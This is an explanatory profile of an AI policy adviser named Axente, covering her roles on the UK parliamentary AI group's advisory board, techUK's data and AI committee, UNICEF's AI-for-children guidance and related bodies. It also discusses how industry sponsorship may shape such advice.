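An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and members of the House of Lords who share an interest. APPGs have no official status within Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, which reproduces the group's entries in the official register. Unlike select committees, they cannot summon witnesses, and the government is not expected to answer their reports. They can only hold meetings, publish and try to persuade.

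Axente advised the MPs and peers who ran the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, which has never been part of the government. Some profiles get this wrong. CogX calls her a member of the "UK Government All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI", and AIMed, which runs events on AI in medicine, puts her on the advisory board of the same body.

Champions Speakers says she joined the board in 2019 and stayed four years. That fits a September 2023 programme in which Big Innovation Centre (2023), the private company that acts as the group's secretariat, does not list her as a board member.

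PwC sponsored the group. The register lists it among the organisations paying Big Innovation Centre to run the group in 2017 and in every yearly entry from 2020 to 2024. The last entries may be out of date, because the list of sponsors in the September 2023 programme does not include PwC.

Axente probably got her seat through PwC's sponsorship. According to the 2023 programme, representatives of partner organisations sit on the advisory board, and it lists thirteen board members, one from each of the thirteen sponsors. This assumes the same rule applied when she joined.

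The board met four times a year to help choose topics and comment on the group's publications. The group planned six evidence meetings a year, each followed by a public brief for parliamentarians. In the first half of 2023 it covered AI in the boardroom, consumer data, industrial strategy and the government's white paper on AI. No profile credits Axente with a particular brief or recommendation.

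Her best-documented contribution in Parliament was to a different group, the APPG on Cyber Security, to which she gave evidence on 23 March 2021. According to the minutes (APPG on Cyber Security, 2021), she told the MPs and peers that companies outside financial services had little awareness of the risks of AI. She also cited the 2020 A-level results, when an algorithm marked down many pupils whose exams had been cancelled, as an example of how not to use algorithms.

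Her main statistic came from a PwC survey in which only 5% of respondents were not using AI, down from 43% in 2019. Stephen Metcalfe, an MP who chaired the AI group, asked how big the companies were, because he feared that the survey had focused on large ones. It was a good question because, by Axente's own description, PwC had approached executives who worked in AI, and they were unlikely to say that their companies didn't use it. The minutes include answers from the other two speakers but none from her.

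### Vice chair, then chair, at techUK

techUK is a trade association, an organisation that companies join and pay to represent their interests. Profiles disagree about whether Axente was chair or vice chair of its committee on data analytics and AI. She was both, at different times.

In April 2020 techUK announced that she was vice chair, under Matt Allison of Vodafone. techUK's *First meeting of new Data Analytics & AI Committee* records that she took over as chair at a meeting on 28 April 2022. Her term had ended by August 2024, when techUK (2024) formed a new committee. techUK's list of members names Arnav Joshi of the law firm Clifford Chance as its chair. Champions Speakers therefore dates her start as chair two years too early, and Jesus College still lists her as vice chair.

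The committee set the direction of techUK's work on data and AI and gave feedback on its replies to government consultations. In 2020 the committee's stated aims included "reducing the business risk and cost for industry". Its members in 2022 came from companies such as NVIDIA, DeepMind, Palantir, Huawei and IBM.

The committee had no formal power outside techUK, but it had access to government officials. A director of technology policy from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport came to Axente's first meeting as chair to report on the National AI Strategy. Axente probably had more influence in this role than on the parliamentary group's board, because she led the committee and techUK's staff were supposed to follow its priorities. How she used that influence is unclear, since techUK does not credit her with a particular policy or reply in any of its announcements.

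### UNICEF's guidance on AI and children

UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, began its AI for Children project in 2019 with money from Finland's foreign ministry. The project's main product is non-binding guidance for governments and companies.

The first draft of UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020) thanks Axente as one of eleven members of its expert advisory board, which gave "overall project support and inputs". Its listed authors are Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, Klara Pigmans of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, and Steven Vosloo and Melanie Penagos of UNICEF.

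Before writing its guidance on AI for children, UNICEF reviewed 19 national AI strategies and found that they paid little attention to children. More than 200 people from 39 countries took part in its expert workshops, and it consulted almost 250 children in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States.

The draft has nine requirements. Suppose a company sells a homework app to schools. The guidance asks it to:

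- support pupils' development and well-being;
- include children in the design;
- treat different groups of pupils fairly;
- protect their data;
- keep them safe;
- explain how the app affects them, and be accountable for it.

The other three are broader. Governments and companies should learn about children's rights, prepare children for a world with AI, and make it possible for everyone to contribute to AI that suits children.

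These aims can conflict. To find out whether the app works badly for disabled pupils, the company may need to know which pupils are disabled, and it should be careful about collecting that sort of data. UNICEF admits in the draft that balancing children's rights is hard and that it does not have all the answers.

*How to design AI for children* (Pauwels, 2021) reports that eight organisations tried the guidance in 2021, and UN News' *Digital Child's Play* reported that the Scottish Government adopted it in its AI strategy. That is more than most statements of AI principles achieve, and UNICEF had counted over 160 of those by 2020. But the organisations in the pilot volunteered, and the case studies describe their experience but don't measure whether children were better off.

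A second version followed in 2021 and a third, UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, in 2025. The third version has ten requirements and begins with regulation, oversight and compliance, which had no requirement of their own in the draft. It also covers AI companions, child labour in the supply chain, AI-generated sexual abuse material and the use of AI in armed conflict. UNICEF's *AI for children* page lists Axente in the current advisory group too, under techUK's committee instead of PwC.

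### The World Economic Forum's toolkit

Axente was on the advisory board of Generation AI, a related World Economic Forum project, according to Jesus College and Champions Speakers.

The project's main result was the AI for Children Toolkit, which the World Economic Forum (2022) published that March. It asks companies to make technology that is fair, inclusive, responsible, safe and transparent, or FIRST for short. It also proposes a label for AI products. The label on a talking teddy bear, for example, would show parents how the bear uses AI, how a child interacts with it and how they can protect the child's privacy.

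The Forum's *C-suite and corporate decision-makers’ checklist*, part of the toolkit, adds duties for executives, who should know the law, hire child development experts as well as engineers, train their teams and report on compliance in simple language. They should also arrange internal oversight, but outside oversight only "if possible". That is a serious weakness, because parents can't examine a product's software themselves and have to trust whoever did.

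Seth Bergeson, a PwC fellow at the Forum, was leading the project in February 2021, and its main corporate partners were PwC, LEGO, Salesforce and Dell, according to The Innovator's *Is Your Company Ready For Generation AI?*. A senior PwC partner said in the Forum's announcement that the firm had helped develop the toolkit. Neither the announcement nor the executives' checklist names Axente, so the only evidence of her own role comes from her biographies.

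### Her argument about children

Axente argued that children need protection because they have no control over the technology they use. "The kids didn't choose the algorithm or the platform," she said in the speakers' agency interview published by European Business Magazine, adding that they have no agency. She argued that today's designers are also setting norms for the next generation, who will suffer the consequences if the designers get it wrong.

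UNICEF's draft supports much of this. Software can affect children who never use a device, for instance when it helps decide a family's welfare payments or housing application. Children are also less able than adults to understand such software or to get wrong data about them corrected.

Saying that children have "no agency" goes too far. UNICEF reports that more than a third of 9- to 11-year-olds in Argentina turn to ChatGPT for information, and presumably many of them chose to. The children in UNICEF's workshops also had opinions about AI, including a Swedish participant who was excited and wanted to learn it straight away.

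Other people, such as parents, schools and officials, make choices for children that adults can make for themselves, like whether to join a platform, though adults don't choose most algorithms either. If that is right, teaching children about AI can't solve the problem by itself, because a pupil who understands exactly how the homework app works still has to use it if the school insists. Axente said she speaks up for education, policy, culture and awareness, and by her own reasoning policy should come first.

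### NATO, standards bodies and Cambridge

NATO's Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies gives the alliance independent advice on subjects such as quantum technology, biotechnology and responsible innovation. In autumn 2022, NATO appointed twelve experts from twelve countries, including Romania and the United Kingdom, for two years (NATO, 2022). Their role also included supporting DIANA, NATO's programme for defence start-ups, and the NATO Innovation Fund. They had no authority over weapons or budgets.

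NATO did not name the group's members in its announcement. Champions Speakers dates Axente's membership from 2022, when the group was appointed, but also calls her a current member. Her term would have ended in autumn 2024 unless NATO extended it. This evidence is not enough to credit her with any results the group may have published.

Jesus College says she belongs to "BSI/ISO & IEEE AI standard groups". BSI, the British Standards Institution, represents the UK at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), while IEEE is an association of engineers that publishes its own standards. No profile names a committee she sat on or a standard she worked on.

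The UK Open Multimodal AI Network also lists her as an adviser to OECD.AI, the OECD's site and expert network for AI policy, without giving a role or dates.

Axente is a senior research associate of the Intellectual Forum, a centre at Jesus College, Cambridge. Champions Speakers dates the post from 2022. It is a college affiliation, and there is no sign that it is a salaried university job.

She also co-edited *Human-Centered AI: A Multidisciplinary Perspective for Policy-Makers, Auditors, and Users* with Catherine Régis, Jean-Louis Denis and Atsuo Kishimoto. Its contributors discuss how to design, govern and audit AI around people's needs and rights. The book came out in 2024, though the Motivational Speakers Agency dates it to 2022.

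### Should companies advise on the rules?

There is a good case for having people like Axente on these bodies. Companies build and buy much of the world's AI, and officials who don't know how companies work may write rules that nobody can follow. On UNICEF's 2020 advisory board, she was the only member listed under a company. The others came from universities, charities, standards bodies and similar organisations. The board needed someone who knew how product teams apply principles when they have a deadline.

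Companies could use the same seats to protect themselves. In 2022 the House of Commons Committee on Standards warned that businesses could in effect buy access to parliamentarians through APPGs. Big Innovation Centre came close to advertising this in its 2021 membership leaflet for the AI group, which offered an "opportunity to impact the financial, social, political and regulatory future".

A year later the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists investigated Big Innovation Centre itself, after The Guardian published an article about an event held by the APPG on Blockchain, for which the company also worked. The office's *Summary of investigation* (2023) records that the registrar first wrote to the company in May and got a full reply only after issuing a formal notice in September. In October he concluded that it had not done any unregistered lobbying.

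This clearance is limited, because the registrar relied on the company's written assurances and the law covers only paid lobbying of ministers and the most senior officials. The law does not cover a company that pays to sit on a board advising backbench MPs.

Influence can also be hard to see from outside. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, wrote in Der Tagesspiegel in 2019 that industry dominated the group. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the term was dropped before the guidelines were published, so readers would not have known about it.

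Nothing suggests that Axente weakened a text in this way, but the risk varies among the bodies she advised. techUK speaks openly for industry, so officials know how to read its advice. UNICEF had a government funder, named its authors and consulted widely. The parliamentary group is the most troubling, because its advisers' employers paid for it and it carried Parliament's name. It published recordings of its evidence meetings, but its programme mentions no recordings or minutes of the board meetings, which influenced the choice of topics.

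The group still had a permanent advisory board and the same secretariat in June 2026, according to Big Innovation Centre (2026). It could keep the expertise and remove much of the suspicion by publishing the board's minutes and giving some seats to organisations that can't pay, such as children's charities and trade unions.
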